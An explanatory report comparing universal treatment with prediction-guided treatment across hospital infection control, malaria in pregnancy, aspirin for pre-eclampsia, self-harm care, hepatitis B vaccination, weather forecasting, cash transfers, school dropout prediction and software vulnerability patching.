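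Universal treatment would have an advantage over treatment guided by even a perfect MRSA test, because chlorhexidine kills many kinds of bacteria and the swabs detect only MRSA. *Strategies to prevent methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus transmission and infection in acute-care hospitals* (Popovich, Aureden and colleagues, 2023) reports that *Staphylococcus aureus* causes about 23% of infections in intensive care in North America, and that 44% of those are MRSA. MRSA therefore accounts for only about one infection in ten. Most future infections would occur in patients the test did not flag, who could also have benefited from the washes.

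Screening also takes time and misses some carriers. *Impact of active screening for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) and decolonization* lists no false negatives and no delay among the advantages of treating everyone. Rooney, Lancaster and colleagues (2024) report in *Staphylococcal aureus outbreaks in neonatal intensive care units* that, in one programme with weekly swabs, 42% of MRSA infections occurred in babies with no earlier positive swab. Many of the other babies became infected soon after they acquired the bacteria, with a median gap of five days.

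A positive swab usually leads to isolation, which is expensive and may harm patients. Sprague and colleagues put the cost of isolation at $400 to $2,000 per patient per day. They also cite a study in which isolated patients had 20 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days, compared with 3 among other patients. The isolated patients may have been sicker, but staff also entered their rooms about half as often. Universal decolonisation avoids the expense and possible harm of isolation only if hospitals stop isolating carriers, and Rooney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether they can do so safely. The saving on screening, about $50 per patient, is more certain.

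The treatment's immediate side effects were small. Sprague and colleagues reported that seven patients had mild skin irritation. They also found that universal decolonisation prevented one bloodstream infection for every 99 patients. If preventing an infection is worth $25,000, the value that James and colleagues used for general wards, the benefit is about $250 per patient treated. The treatment would then be worthwhile unless the washes, the ointment and any later harm together cost more than that per patient.

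Resistance is the most important later harm. Mupirocin kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones with less competition, so giving it to everyone could make it less effective for future patients. Sprague and colleagues note that the trial did not study mupirocin resistance. Rooney and colleagues report that resistance emerged in some newborn units that treated every baby. A trial that follows patients only during their hospital stay can easily miss resistance that builds up over years.

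This uncertainty helps explain why American guidance has not made decolonisation routine. Popovich and colleagues class both universal and targeted decolonisation as additional approaches, for use where essential measures such as monitoring have failed to control MRSA. They use this category for interventions that probably work but may have undesirable effects, be supported by weak evidence or cost a lot for their benefit.

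The balance between benefit and burden also depends on the patients. In general wards, where most patients have a much lower risk of bloodstream infection, universal bathing had no clear overall benefit. Premature babies have a high risk, but treating them also carries a high burden because chlorhexidine can burn their skin and mupirocin passes into their blood with unknown effects.

A newborn service in Leeds, England, dealt with this by combining strategies. After eight MRSA bloodstream infections in 2008–2009, it began washing all babies above 28 weeks' gestation daily with a milder antiseptic, leaving out more premature babies because of their fragile skin. Many of the later bloodstream infections with ordinary *Staphylococcus aureus* were in babies born before 28 weeks, so in 2014 the service started screening them and decolonising those who tested positive.

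Rooney and colleagues report that their neonatal service in Leeds has had no MRSA bloodstream infections since 2009, and that bloodstream infections with methicillin-sensitive *S. aureus* fell after 2014. The service also hired nurses, changed its cleaning and retrained its staff, so no one can tell how much the washing or screening contributed. Still, it makes sense to use a test to decide whether to treat the babies for whom treatment is most burdensome.

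### Malaria in pregnancy

Malaria parasites can collect in the placenta of a pregnant woman who feels well. They can make her anaemic and cause her baby to be born early or underweight. Where malaria is endemic, WHO (2022) strongly recommends giving all pregnant women antimalarial medicine at set intervals. The usual drug is sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, which women take as a single dose at antenatal visits from the second trimester.

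Parasites in much of Africa have become resistant to this drug. Researchers therefore tried giving women a rapid test at each visit and treating those who tested positive with a newer artemisinin-based drug. The rapid tests detect parasite proteins in a drop of blood.

*Intermittent screening and treatment with artemisinin-combination therapy versus intermittent preventive treatment* (Gutman, Khairallah and colleagues, 2021) pooled five African trials with 10,821 pregnancies. All five compared giving every woman the older drug with giving a newer drug only to women who tested positive. Screening therefore had the advantage of a better drug, especially in Kenya and Malawi, where resistance to the older drug was high.

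Screening still did no better. The risk of a baby being premature, underweight or small for its stage of pregnancy was the same under both strategies (relative risk 1.00, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.05). Women in the screening groups were 21% more likely to have malaria with symptoms during pregnancy, and their babies weighed 28 grams less on average.

Two trials gave the same newer drug, dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine, under both strategies, so the effect of the strategy can be separated from that of the drug. The table shows the share of women with malaria at delivery in these two trials and in a third trial, from Malawi.

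| Trial | Drug for everyone | Malaria with treat-all | Malaria with screening and the newer drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Older | 40.8% | 48.7% |
| Kenya | Older | 10% | 13% |
| Kenya | Newer | 3% | 13% |
| Indonesia | Newer | 11.6% | 11.8% |

The Kenyan trial, *Intermittent screening and treatment or intermittent preventive treatment with dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine* (Desai, Gutman and colleagues, 2015), had about 500 women in each of three groups. According to NEJM Journal Watch, treating everyone worked much better than screening first when both strategies used the same drug.

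#### Why screening missed so much

The tests missed many infections. In *Scheduled Intermittent Screening with Rapid Diagnostic Tests and Treatment with Dihydroartemisinin-Piperaquine*, Madanitsa, Kalilani and colleagues (2016) followed 1,873 women in Malawi and compared the rapid tests with a more sensitive genetic test. The rapid tests detected about 45% of infections in women in their first or second pregnancy, and about 30% in women in later pregnancies. They did better at the first antenatal visit, detecting over 80% of infections in the trials that Gutman and colleagues reviewed.

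Infections below the test's detection limit may still do harm. In the pooled data, each one was associated with a 13% higher risk of low birth weight and a 35% higher risk of premature birth. These associations are observational, but they remain after adjustment for the number of detectable infections.

Even a perfect rapid test would have shown only whether a woman was infected that day, but the decision to treat her also depended on her risk of later infection. Treatment protects against new infections for some weeks, and a woman who correctly tests negative goes without that protection. Gutman and colleagues estimate that women in the treat-all groups were protected for three to six times as much of their pregnancy as women in the screening groups.

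The older drug may also have benefits unrelated to malaria. In Kenya, babies weighed more when their mothers took the older drug than when their mothers took the newer one, although the newer one prevented much more malaria, possibly because the older drug also acts on some other infections. If so, some women who would never have had malaria still benefited from treatment, and counting them as false positives makes treat-all look more wasteful than it was.

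#### The case for screening

Screening reduced the amount of treatment. Across the four trials with individual records, about 5,200 women in the screening groups took 3,053 courses, while a similar number in the treat-all groups took 13,247. Birth outcomes were about the same, so screening would be attractive if each course were a serious burden, but the older drug is a single dose. The artemisinin drugs take three days, and Gutman and colleagues say screening costs more overall.

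Some of the apparent disadvantages of screening may also be due to chance. In Malawi, 2.6% of women in the screening group lost the pregnancy, compared with 1.3% under treat-all, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. The Kenyan trial found no such excess.

The Indonesian trial took place where malaria is less common. Ahmed, Poespoprodjo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy and safety of intermittent preventive treatment and intermittent screening and treatment*, assigned 78 antenatal clinics to monthly treatment for all, monthly screening, or the existing policy of screening once at the first visit. They enrolled 2,279 women in Papua, where transmission was moderate, and on the island of Sumba, where it was low.

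Overall, monthly screening seemed to work as well as treating everyone. But only 5.7% of women at the monthly screening clinics had malaria when they enrolled, compared with 10.6% at the treat-all clinics, so the comparison favored screening. Monthly screening also found no more infected women than screening once, despite using nearly four times as many tests. About 90% of the infections that genetic testing found were too light for the rapid tests to detect.

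After adjustment, malaria at delivery was 35% less common with treat-all than with monthly screening in Papua, but rates did not differ significantly on Sumba. Only one of the 698 women on Sumba who had a rapid test at enrolment was positive. Women there also had significantly more adverse pregnancy outcomes under treat-all than under single screening. This may be due to chance, but it does not support treating everyone where few people would benefit. Ahmed and colleagues support monthly treatment only where transmission is moderate or high.

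None of the trials took place where parasites with the highest level of resistance to the older drug are common, so screening might still do better there. Better drugs are another solution. In *Dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine plus sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine versus either drug alone for intermittent preventive treatment*, Kakuru, Kizza and colleagues (2025) compare the older drug, a newer one, and the two combined as preventive treatment without screening.

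### Aspirin against pre-eclampsia

Pre-eclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy in which high blood pressure can damage the mother's organs and force doctors to deliver the baby early. A low daily dose of aspirin, started before 16 weeks, lowers the risk of the preterm form, which develops before 37 weeks. The main trial, ASPRE, screened 26,941 women and randomly assigned 1,776 at high predicted risk to aspirin or a placebo. Preterm pre-eclampsia occurred in 1.6% of the aspirin group and 4.3% of the placebo group.

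Like the tuberculosis trial of RISK11, ASPRE tested treatment only in people a model had flagged. Rottenstreich (2024), in *Controversies and Clarifications Regarding the Role of Aspirin in Preeclampsia Prevention*, notes that no randomised trial had tested giving aspirin to every pregnant woman, and that no major organisation recommended doing so. The two most relevant recent studies don't fill this gap.

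#### A hospital that gave aspirin to everyone

In August 2022, a public hospital in Dallas, Texas, began giving aspirin to all patients who came for antenatal care by 16 weeks. Before that, it had not recommended aspirin to anyone, whatever their risk. *Universal Aspirin Administration for Prevention of Preeclampsia* (Duryea, Ambia and colleagues, 2026) compared two cohorts of 18,457 patients, one from before the change and one from after.

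The rate of severe pre-eclampsia fell from 7.12% to 5.19%, a 27% reduction, or about one case fewer for every 52 patients. The reported 29% reduction comes from the odds ratio of 0.71 rather than from the rates. Heavy bleeding after birth fell slightly, from 9.5% to 8.9%, which is reassuring because bleeding is the main worry about aspirin.

A before-and-after study can't show that aspirin caused the change. The earlier period began in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and other aspects of care or diagnosis may have changed. The results also suggest that more of the later patients were at high risk. The odds ratio was 0.72 among patients with long-standing high blood pressure and 0.63 among the rest. If the mix of patients had stayed the same, the overall odds ratio would probably have been between these two, and closer to 0.63 if most patients did not have the condition. It was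 0.71. If more of the later patients were at high risk, aspirin may have worked better than this figure implies.

The study compares treat-all with treat-none, so even if aspirin caused the whole reduction, giving it only to high-risk patients might have achieved most of the same benefit. That policy might not have spared many people treatment in this hospital, since the researchers say most of its patients were at moderate or high risk.

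#### A model that compared two screening methods

*First Trimester Screening for Preterm Preeclampsia in the United Kingdom* (Ani, Poon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 pregnancies to compare two ways of choosing who should take aspirin. NICE, which issues health guidance in England, recommends a checklist of risk factors such as diabetes and a first pregnancy. The Fetal Medicine Foundation's method combines a woman's history with her blood pressure, an ultrasound measurement of blood flow to the womb and a blood test for the protein PlGF.

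Both methods flag about one woman in ten, but the combined test detects 81.7% of preterm cases, compared with 41.5% for the checklist. For every 10,000 women, replacing the checklist with the combined test would prevent 16 more preterm cases and save £3,191, or about 32p per woman. The combined test had only a 59% probability of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY.

Roche Diagnostics, which sells tests for pre-eclampsia, funded the analysis, and two of its five authors work for the company. The published results only weakly support including the blood test. The combined test without the blood test would save £97,209 compared with the checklist. Adding the blood test reduces that saving by about £94,000 and gains less than 0.2 QALYs, at a cost of more than £500,000 per QALY. The conclusion that the full test is cost-effective holds only in comparison with the checklist.

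The analysis also leaves out universal aspirin, but its inputs allow a rough estimate. They are an estimate of about 86 preterm cases per 10,000 pregnancies without aspirin, and the assumptions that aspirin prevents 62% of cases in women who take it and that 75% of women do. If the same effect and uptake held when every woman was offered aspirin, the results would be as follows.

| Who is offered aspirin | Women offered it | Preterm cases |
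|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 86 |
| Women flagged by the checklist | About 1,000 | 69 |
| Women flagged by the combined test | About 1,000 | 53 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 46 |

Offering aspirin to every woman prevents the most cases. It prevents one more case than the checklist for about every 390 additional women offered aspirin. The figure rises to about 1,200 when compared with the combined test, because women who screen negative on that test have a risk of only about 0.17%.

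This small advantage could disappear if women took aspirin less reliably under a universal policy, as Rottenstreich expects. If fewer than 61% took it, universal aspirin would prevent fewer cases than the combined test. In Dallas, about 80% of patients who came early enough received the tablets, according to pharmacy records, but the records don't show how many took them. Targeting doesn't guarantee good adherence either. Ani and colleagues cite a study in which only 23% of women flagged by the checklist took aspirin throughout pregnancy. In their model, the combined test costs £153,024 per QALY compared with the checklist if adherence is 50%.

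The estimate also assumes that aspirin works equally well in women the test does not flag, which nobody has tested. A trial comparing universal aspirin with the combined test would have to be very large, because the expected difference is only seven cases per 10,000 women.

Doctors may be able to reduce the burden of aspirin by stopping it early. In the StopPRE trial, which Rottenstreich describes, 968 high-risk women already taking aspirin had a reassuring blood test at 24 to 28 weeks. Those randomly assigned to stop had no clear increase in preterm pre-eclampsia and 37% fewer bleeding complications. A universal programme could in principle start everyone on aspirin and use a later test to decide who should continue, but StopPRE included only women the combined test had flagged.

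### Two policies on prediction

Health authorities sometimes drop or adopt prediction without a trial that directly compares the strategies. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE told clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It recommended instead that everyone who comes for help after self-harm have a psychosocial assessment of their circumstances, needs and safety.

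The arithmetic of rare outcomes supports this advice. Suppose that one in 200 of these patients will die by suicide within a year, and that a scale has a sensitivity and specificity of 60%. Flagged patients would have a 0.75% risk of suicide that year, and unflagged patients 0.33%. More than 99% of flagged patients would not die by suicide that year, and 40% of the deaths would be among unflagged patients, who would be sent away if the scale were used to decide who gets treatment.

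NICE's treat-all policy covers only the assessment. Clinicians still decide who needs therapy or a hospital bed, based on each person's needs rather than a predicted outcome. This also avoids assuming that a particular treatment would most help the people at highest risk.

American policy has moved both towards and away from universal hepatitis B vaccination. The virus damages the liver, and most babies who catch it at birth remain infected for life. In the 1980s, the United States vaccinated only high-risk groups, which later included babies whose mothers tested positive. This approach missed many people, some of whom had no recognised risk factor, and in 1991 the country began recommending the vaccine for all infants.

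In December 2025, the federal vaccine advisory committee voted to limit the routine recommendation for a hepatitis B vaccine dose at birth to babies whose mothers had tested positive or whose status was unknown. For other babies, parents and doctors would decide case by case. The American Academy of Pediatrics rejected the change and still recommended the birth dose for every newborn. The dispute continued into 2026.

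Supporters of individual decisions point out that a baby whose mother tests negative has a very low risk of catching the virus at birth. Some countries with little hepatitis B, such as Denmark, vaccinate only babies of infected mothers. Supporters of the universal dose reply that hospitals can miss or misrecord a test result, a mother may become infected after her test, and a baby can catch the virus from someone else at home. They regard the dose as cheap and very safe protection against these risks. The mother's test is a much stronger predictor than a self-harm scale, so the argument is mainly about how reliably the health system acts on the result and how much risk remains when it is negative.

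### Effects on other people

In the 1,000-person example, treatment affects only the person who receives it. Decolonisation, malaria drugs and vaccines can also affect others, by reducing the spread of infection or by encouraging resistance. Let *e* be the benefit to others of treating one more person, and *h* the harm to others. Treatment then pays when *p* is greater than

(*c* + *h* − *e*) / (*rL*).

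Even small effects can change the best strategy. At a burden of £16, the threshold in the example is 8% and the model is better than treat-all. If each treatment also gave other people £3 worth of protection, the threshold would fall to 6.5%, below the 6.9% risk among unflagged people, and treat-all would be better. Conversely, treat-all is best at a burden of £10, but if each treatment caused £4 of future harm through resistance, the threshold would rise to 7% and the model would be slightly better.

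Treatment can also benefit people well outside the place that pays for it. *Beyond the Intensive Care Unit (ICU)* reports a simulation of hospitals in Orange County, California, in which intensive care units switched from screening and isolation to universal decolonisation. After a year, the county had 72 fewer MRSA carriers, but only 20 of that reduction occurred in intensive care. An evaluation of those units alone would have missed nearly three quarters of the reduction. The simulation assumed that decolonisation was 90% effective, which may be optimistic, since Rooney and colleagues review studies in which 38% of treated newborns became carriers again during their stay.

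The formula uses the same *e* and *h* for everyone, but they can differ between flagged and unflagged people. Decolonising a carrier removes a source of infection, while treating a non-carrier only makes that person less likely to become a carrier. If most of the benefit to others comes from treating carriers, but every course of treatment adds to the harm from resistance, the case for targeting is stronger. Trials that randomise whole hospitals capture some of the reduction in spread, but they may end before resistance appears.

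### Burden, signal and spillovers compared

| Case | Treatment burden | Signal | Effects on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decolonisation in intensive care | Low, apart from premature babies | Detects only one cause of infection | Less spread, but possible resistance |
| Preventive malaria treatment | Fairly low, but repeated | Rapid tests miss many infections and can't predict new ones | Possible resistance |
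| Aspirin in pregnancy | Low, with some risk of bleeding | Moderate for the checklist, strong for the combined test | Few beyond the mother and baby |
| Assessment after self-harm | Mainly staff time | Weak | Uses time that other patients may need |
| Hepatitis B vaccine at birth | Very low | Strong, if the result is correct and reaches the ward | Fewer people who can pass on the virus |

The burden per person is fairly low in all five cases, so it can't alone explain why the evidence for treating everyone is stronger in some than in others. The same malaria drug, on the same schedule, was worth giving to everyone in Papua but not on Sumba. Chlorhexidine bathing helped in intensive care but did little in general wards. In each comparison, treatment was equally easy to give in both settings, but people had much less to gain from it where the outcome was rarer.

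An accurate test weakens the case for treat-all when the people it doesn't flag have very little risk, as with the combined test for pre-eclampsia. But accuracy for one condition is not enough if treatment also has benefits the test does not predict. Using MRSA swabs and malaria tests to decide whom to treat left out people whom treatment would have protected from something the test did not measure, such as a different bacterium or an infection acquired the following week.

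## How the choice is made outside medicine

Fruit growers, welfare agencies, schools, software companies and regulators also have to choose between treating every case and acting on a prediction. They differ from hospitals in their treatments, the signals they use and the consequences of a false positive.

| Field | Treatment | Signal | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Protecting crops, roads or equipment | A forecast | One unnecessary round of protection |
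| Cash transfers | A payment to a household | Poverty predicted from things such as housing and family size | Money that a poor household could have had |
| Schools | Extra help for a student | A dropout risk score | Staff time, and possibly stigma |
| Software security | Fixing a flaw promptly | The predicted chance that attackers will use it | Engineers' time and the risk of an outage |
| Chemical safety | Restricting a chemical | Laboratory and animal tests | The loss of a useful, harmless product |

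### Protecting against bad weather

Meteorologists were studying this choice before Pauker and Kassirer brought the treatment threshold into medicine in 1975. Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* traces research on the economic value of forecasts back to a 1966 paper by Murphy. In the cost-loss model, protecting against an event costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and anyone who is unprotected when it happens loses *L*. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains that users gain most by protecting themselves whenever the event's probability exceeds *C*/*L*. This ratio is the treatment threshold *c*/(*rL*) with *r* equal to 1, because the model assumes that protection prevents the whole loss.

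Someone without a forecast knows only how often the event usually happens. It is best to always protect if that frequency is above *C*/*L* and to never protect otherwise.

Suppose frost occurs on 10 of every 100 spring nights and destroys £1,000 worth of fruit each time unless the grower runs heaters. A forecast predicts 8 of the 10 frosts and gives false alarms on 9 of the other 90 nights. The table shows the grower's total costs over 100 nights. The last column shows how much the forecast saves over the cheaper of the two simple strategies, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save.

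| Cost of heating for one night | Always heat | Never heat | Follow the forecast | Share of a perfect forecast's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £2,000 | £10,000 | £2,340 | Below zero |
| £50 | £5,000 | £10,000 | £2,850 | 48% |
| £100 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £3,700 | 70% |
| £200 | £20,000 | £10,000 | £5,400 | 58% |
| £400 | £40,000 | £10,000 | £8,800 | 20% |
| £500 | £50,000 | £10,000 | £10,500 | Below zero |

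The forecast is most useful when protection costs £100 a night, because the cost-loss ratio then equals the usual frequency of frost. At that cost, the forecast achieves 70% of a perfect forecast's saving, which is its hit rate (80%) minus its false alarm rate (10%). By the same rule, the model in the 1,000-person example can achieve at most 20% of the gain from perfect prediction.

Meteorologists call the figure in the last column potential economic value. ECMWF points out that, for a given event and forecasting system, it depends only on the user's cost-loss ratio. The same frost forecast is therefore very useful to one grower and worse than no forecast to a neighbour with cheap heaters. ECMWF's *Decisions, decisions* advises users whose value is below zero to ignore the forecast and either always protect or never protect.

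Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no forecast has a single cut-off for everybody. Many forecasters now run a weather model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, called an ensemble, and use the share of runs that produce frost as its probability. A grower with cheap heaters can then light them at a 5% chance of frost, while one with expensive heaters waits for 40%. The cost-loss model implies that probabilities are useful for yes-or-no decisions, because users with different costs need to act at different probabilities, though Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a common belief that they are no use for such decisions.

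The evidence supports ensembles. Zhu (2001) found that a much wider range of users could benefit from an ensemble than from a single forecast of equal or higher resolution. ECMWF found that its ensemble was worth more than its high-resolution single forecast at every cost-loss ratio. Some of this advantage comes from information the single forecast lacks. According to NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, an ensemble indicates how reliable the forecast is on a particular day, so some users could not benefit from the single forecast even if it were converted into probabilities using its past record.

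These are potential values, which users may not achieve. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a user has to choose a cut-off from past performance, which can mislead if the sample is small or conditions change, and that the probabilities may need calibration first. Weather forecasters are in a good position to do this because they find out within days whether each forecast was right. A hospital that predicts clots waits weeks or months, and its treatment changes the outcome, whereas heating an orchard doesn't change whether there is a frost.

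### Giving money to poor households

A government can divide cash into smaller amounts, unlike heparin, so a fixed budget can always reach every household, but each then gets less. Few households in poor countries have formal income records, so governments that want to target payments often use a proxy-means test, which predicts a household's standard of living from characteristics officials can observe.

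Suppose a government has £60,000 for 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor. A universal payment gives every household £60. A targeted payment gives £240 to each of the 250 households that a proxy-means test flags, including 120 of the poor ones. Poor households receive £12,000 in total under the universal scheme and £28,800 under the targeted one, but the targeted scheme gives nothing to 80 of them.

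Administrative costs probably wouldn't change this result. The test would have to cost £35,000, more than half the budget, before poor households as a group received less from targeting than from universal payments. Whether the poor are better off depends more on how much the extra money helps them. Targeting gives four times as much to 60% of poor households, so it does more good if a household benefits at least 1.7 times as much from £240 as from £60. Most very poor households probably do, unless the first few pounds are much more valuable than the rest.

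In *Universal Basic Incomes vs. Targeted Transfers*, Hanna and Olken (2018) similarly conclude that targeted transfers may produce much larger welfare gains than universal ones despite the errors of proxy-means tests, because the same budget gives each poor household much more. But targeting can be unfair, since a test that relies on proxies can pay one family and refuse its equally poor neighbour. If payments shrink as a household's consumption rises, targeting also acts as a tax on becoming better off. Hanna and Olken also discuss targeting by letting communities choose the recipients or by making the programme attractive mainly to people who need it.

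Evidence from nine African countries is less favourable to prediction. In *A Poor Means Test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) found that proxy-means tests helped filter out people who were not poor but also excluded many who were. A basic income, or payments based on a simple scorecard of household demographics, reduced poverty as much or almost as much. They also simulated a budget large enough to end poverty if officials had known exactly who was poor and by how much. No targeting method brought the poverty rate below about three quarters of its original level, and the usual methods were particularly bad at reaching the poorest.

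The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The poverty rate changes only when people cross the poverty line. If every poor household in the example is £50 below the line, universal payments lift all 200 above it and targeted payments lift 120. If each is £200 below, universal payments lift none and targeted payments still lift 120. A measure of welfare would also count the benefit to households that remain below the line.

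A proxy-means test usually predicts average consumption, so it is most accurate for typical households rather than the poorest. Brown and colleagues found that statistical methods designed to focus on poor households generally did better.

A household that is paid by mistake still benefits from the money. The mistake matters mainly because the budget is fixed and a poorer household could have had the payment. The argument for targeting is therefore stronger here than for heparin, because an unnecessary dose of heparin doesn't take one away from another patient.

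### A warning system for school dropouts

In 2012, Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each student to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students, aged around 13 or 14, with whether they finished on time. The system's AUC was 0.80, far better than the Padua score's.

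| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
| Low | 83% | Nearly 97% |

These rates imply that about half of the students who failed to graduate on time had been labeled high-risk. They also make it hard to justify giving intensive help to every student, because even help that always worked could produce only about three more graduates per 100 low-risk students, compared with at least 30 per 100 high-risk students.

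#### Did the labels help?

It is much less clear that the predictions helped. To estimate their effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores were just on either side of a cut-off. These students are almost identical except for their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off suggests that the label made a difference. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk was associated with a rise of 4.8 percentage points in the chance of graduating on time (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), and being labelled moderate rather than low risk with a rise of 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

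These results are compatible with a large benefit or none. An increase of 5 points would be large, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But part of any jump at the cut-off could come from moving help from one student to another. If a counsellor has time for only one more student and chooses the one labelled high-risk, that student's gain appears as a benefit in the comparison even if the other student loses as much. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on students far from the cut-offs, including those at the greatest risk.

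Randomised trials of similar systems have been disappointing. In one, about half of 73 schools adopted a warning system, and after a year they had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

One likely reason is that a school can't tell from a risk score what to do. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, and about two thirds of districts regularly looked at the scores. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. The system ran until 2023 without the data needed to learn which kinds of help worked.

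The label may also do harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former student as saying that listing children as high risk means "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers expect less of a labelled student, a false positive harms that student more than an hour of unnecessary tutoring would. Nobody has measured how often teachers lower their expectations in this way.

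The scores were also poorly calibrated, and the size of the error differed by race. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, White students had scores of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have helped White students before equally vulnerable non-White students.

#### Choosing schools instead of students

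Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. Among the 11% of students ranked most at risk by the model with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% ranked most at risk by the school and district model.

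They conclude that targeting schools would work just as well as targeting individual students. If help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 points, both approaches produce the same number of extra graduates. But if help prevents the same proportion of failures in both groups, individual targeting would prevent about a fifth more, because there are 39 failures per 100 students chosen individually and 32 per 100 chosen by school. Targeting schools could also work better. Students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help, like the college students who responded best to reminders about financial aid.

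School-level targeting needs much less data, doesn't label individual students and allows improvements such as smaller classes, which a school can't give to just one student. Its main drawback is that it misses struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not in the group selected by school-level targeting.

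The approach works in Wisconsin because disadvantage is concentrated there. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts. Evictions in St. Louis were more scattered, so targeting individual properties looked better. Perdomo and colleagues warn that their Wisconsin result may not hold in places like New York City.

### Fixing flaws in software

Researchers have published more than 300,000 security flaws in software, and attackers use only a small fraction of them. Fixing a flaw usually means installing an update, or patch, which takes engineers' time and occasionally breaks something. Few large organisations can patch everything at once, so many have followed a rule of fixing every flaw rated severe under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10.

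A flaw's severity measures how much damage it could do, but is a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, the company that develops the model, compares severity and EPSS on about 239,000 flaws. The final row of the table follows approximately from the other two rows.

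| What to fix | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that address an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Highest EPSS scores | 6% | About the same | 47% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | About 4% |

The severity rule and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) rule each cover about three quarters of the flaws that attackers used in the following month. But the severity rule requires about 17 fixes for each exploited flaw it covers, while EPSS requires about two. Severity is a weak signal, since fixing half of all flaws at random would cover half of the exploited ones.

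The flaws that each rule leaves out also differ in risk. About 2% of flaws with a CVSS score below 7 were exploited, compared with about 1% of those that EPSS left out. Suppose fixing a flaw costs an organisation £150, and leaving an exploited flaw open costs it £10,000 on average. The treatment threshold is then 1.5%, so fixing everything is better than following the severity rule but worse than following EPSS.

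EPSS has since become more accurate. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version for release on 15 June 2026. The new version scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the previous version on the same data, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Severity has not become a better guide, since only 5.1% of flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more were exploited in a more recent comparison, Empirical Security's *Performance*.

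These figures are an imperfect guide for any one organisation because they count attacks detected anywhere in the world. A flaw on a public website is more exposed than the same flaw on an isolated internal machine. EPSS also predicts the chance of an attack, not the damage it would do. A hospital should fix a flaw that could shut down its wards at a much lower probability than one that could deface its home page. Severity therefore still matters to the decision, as a guide to the size of the loss.

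#### Whether AI has changed the answer

AI has made it easier to find and attack software flaws. *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, explains that AI models are very good at working backwards from a patch to an attack on systems that haven't installed it. This shortens the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The paper also advises organisations to prepare for about ten times as many newly found flaws over roughly two years.

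In the example with a threshold of 1.5%, the risk among flaws that EPSS leaves out is about 1%. If AI doubled that risk, fixing everything would become the better strategy. It would also become better if AI tools or automatic updates halved the cost of a fix, because the threshold would fall to 0.75%. But the number of new flaws could also grow beyond what an organisation is able to fix, which would make a good ranking more important.

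Anthropic advises organisations with a security team to start with flaws that attackers are already known to use, and then to fix everything above a chosen EPSS score. It advises people without a security team to turn on automatic updates for every application that offers them. Automatic updates are a treat-all strategy that takes these people almost no effort, while running a prediction system would take expertise they don't have.

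The American government has also become more selective. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered other agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer the rest. The order uses four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, whereas past deadlines averaged two to three weeks. At one agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws would need a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

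Limited capacity explains much of this policy. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. An organisation that can't keep up with flaws already under attack would gain little from a policy of fixing everything immediately. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet even the three-day deadline.

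Security experts disagree about whether prediction can keep up with new flaws and attacks. *Predict, Don’t Enumerate*, an O’Reilly article by a co-creator of EPSS, argues that prediction becomes more necessary as the number of flaws grows. Critics described in daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* say that EPSS relies on data about past attacks and is already obsolete when a new attack can follow within minutes. EPSS also scores only published flaws, and AI models may find many that never enter the public catalogue.

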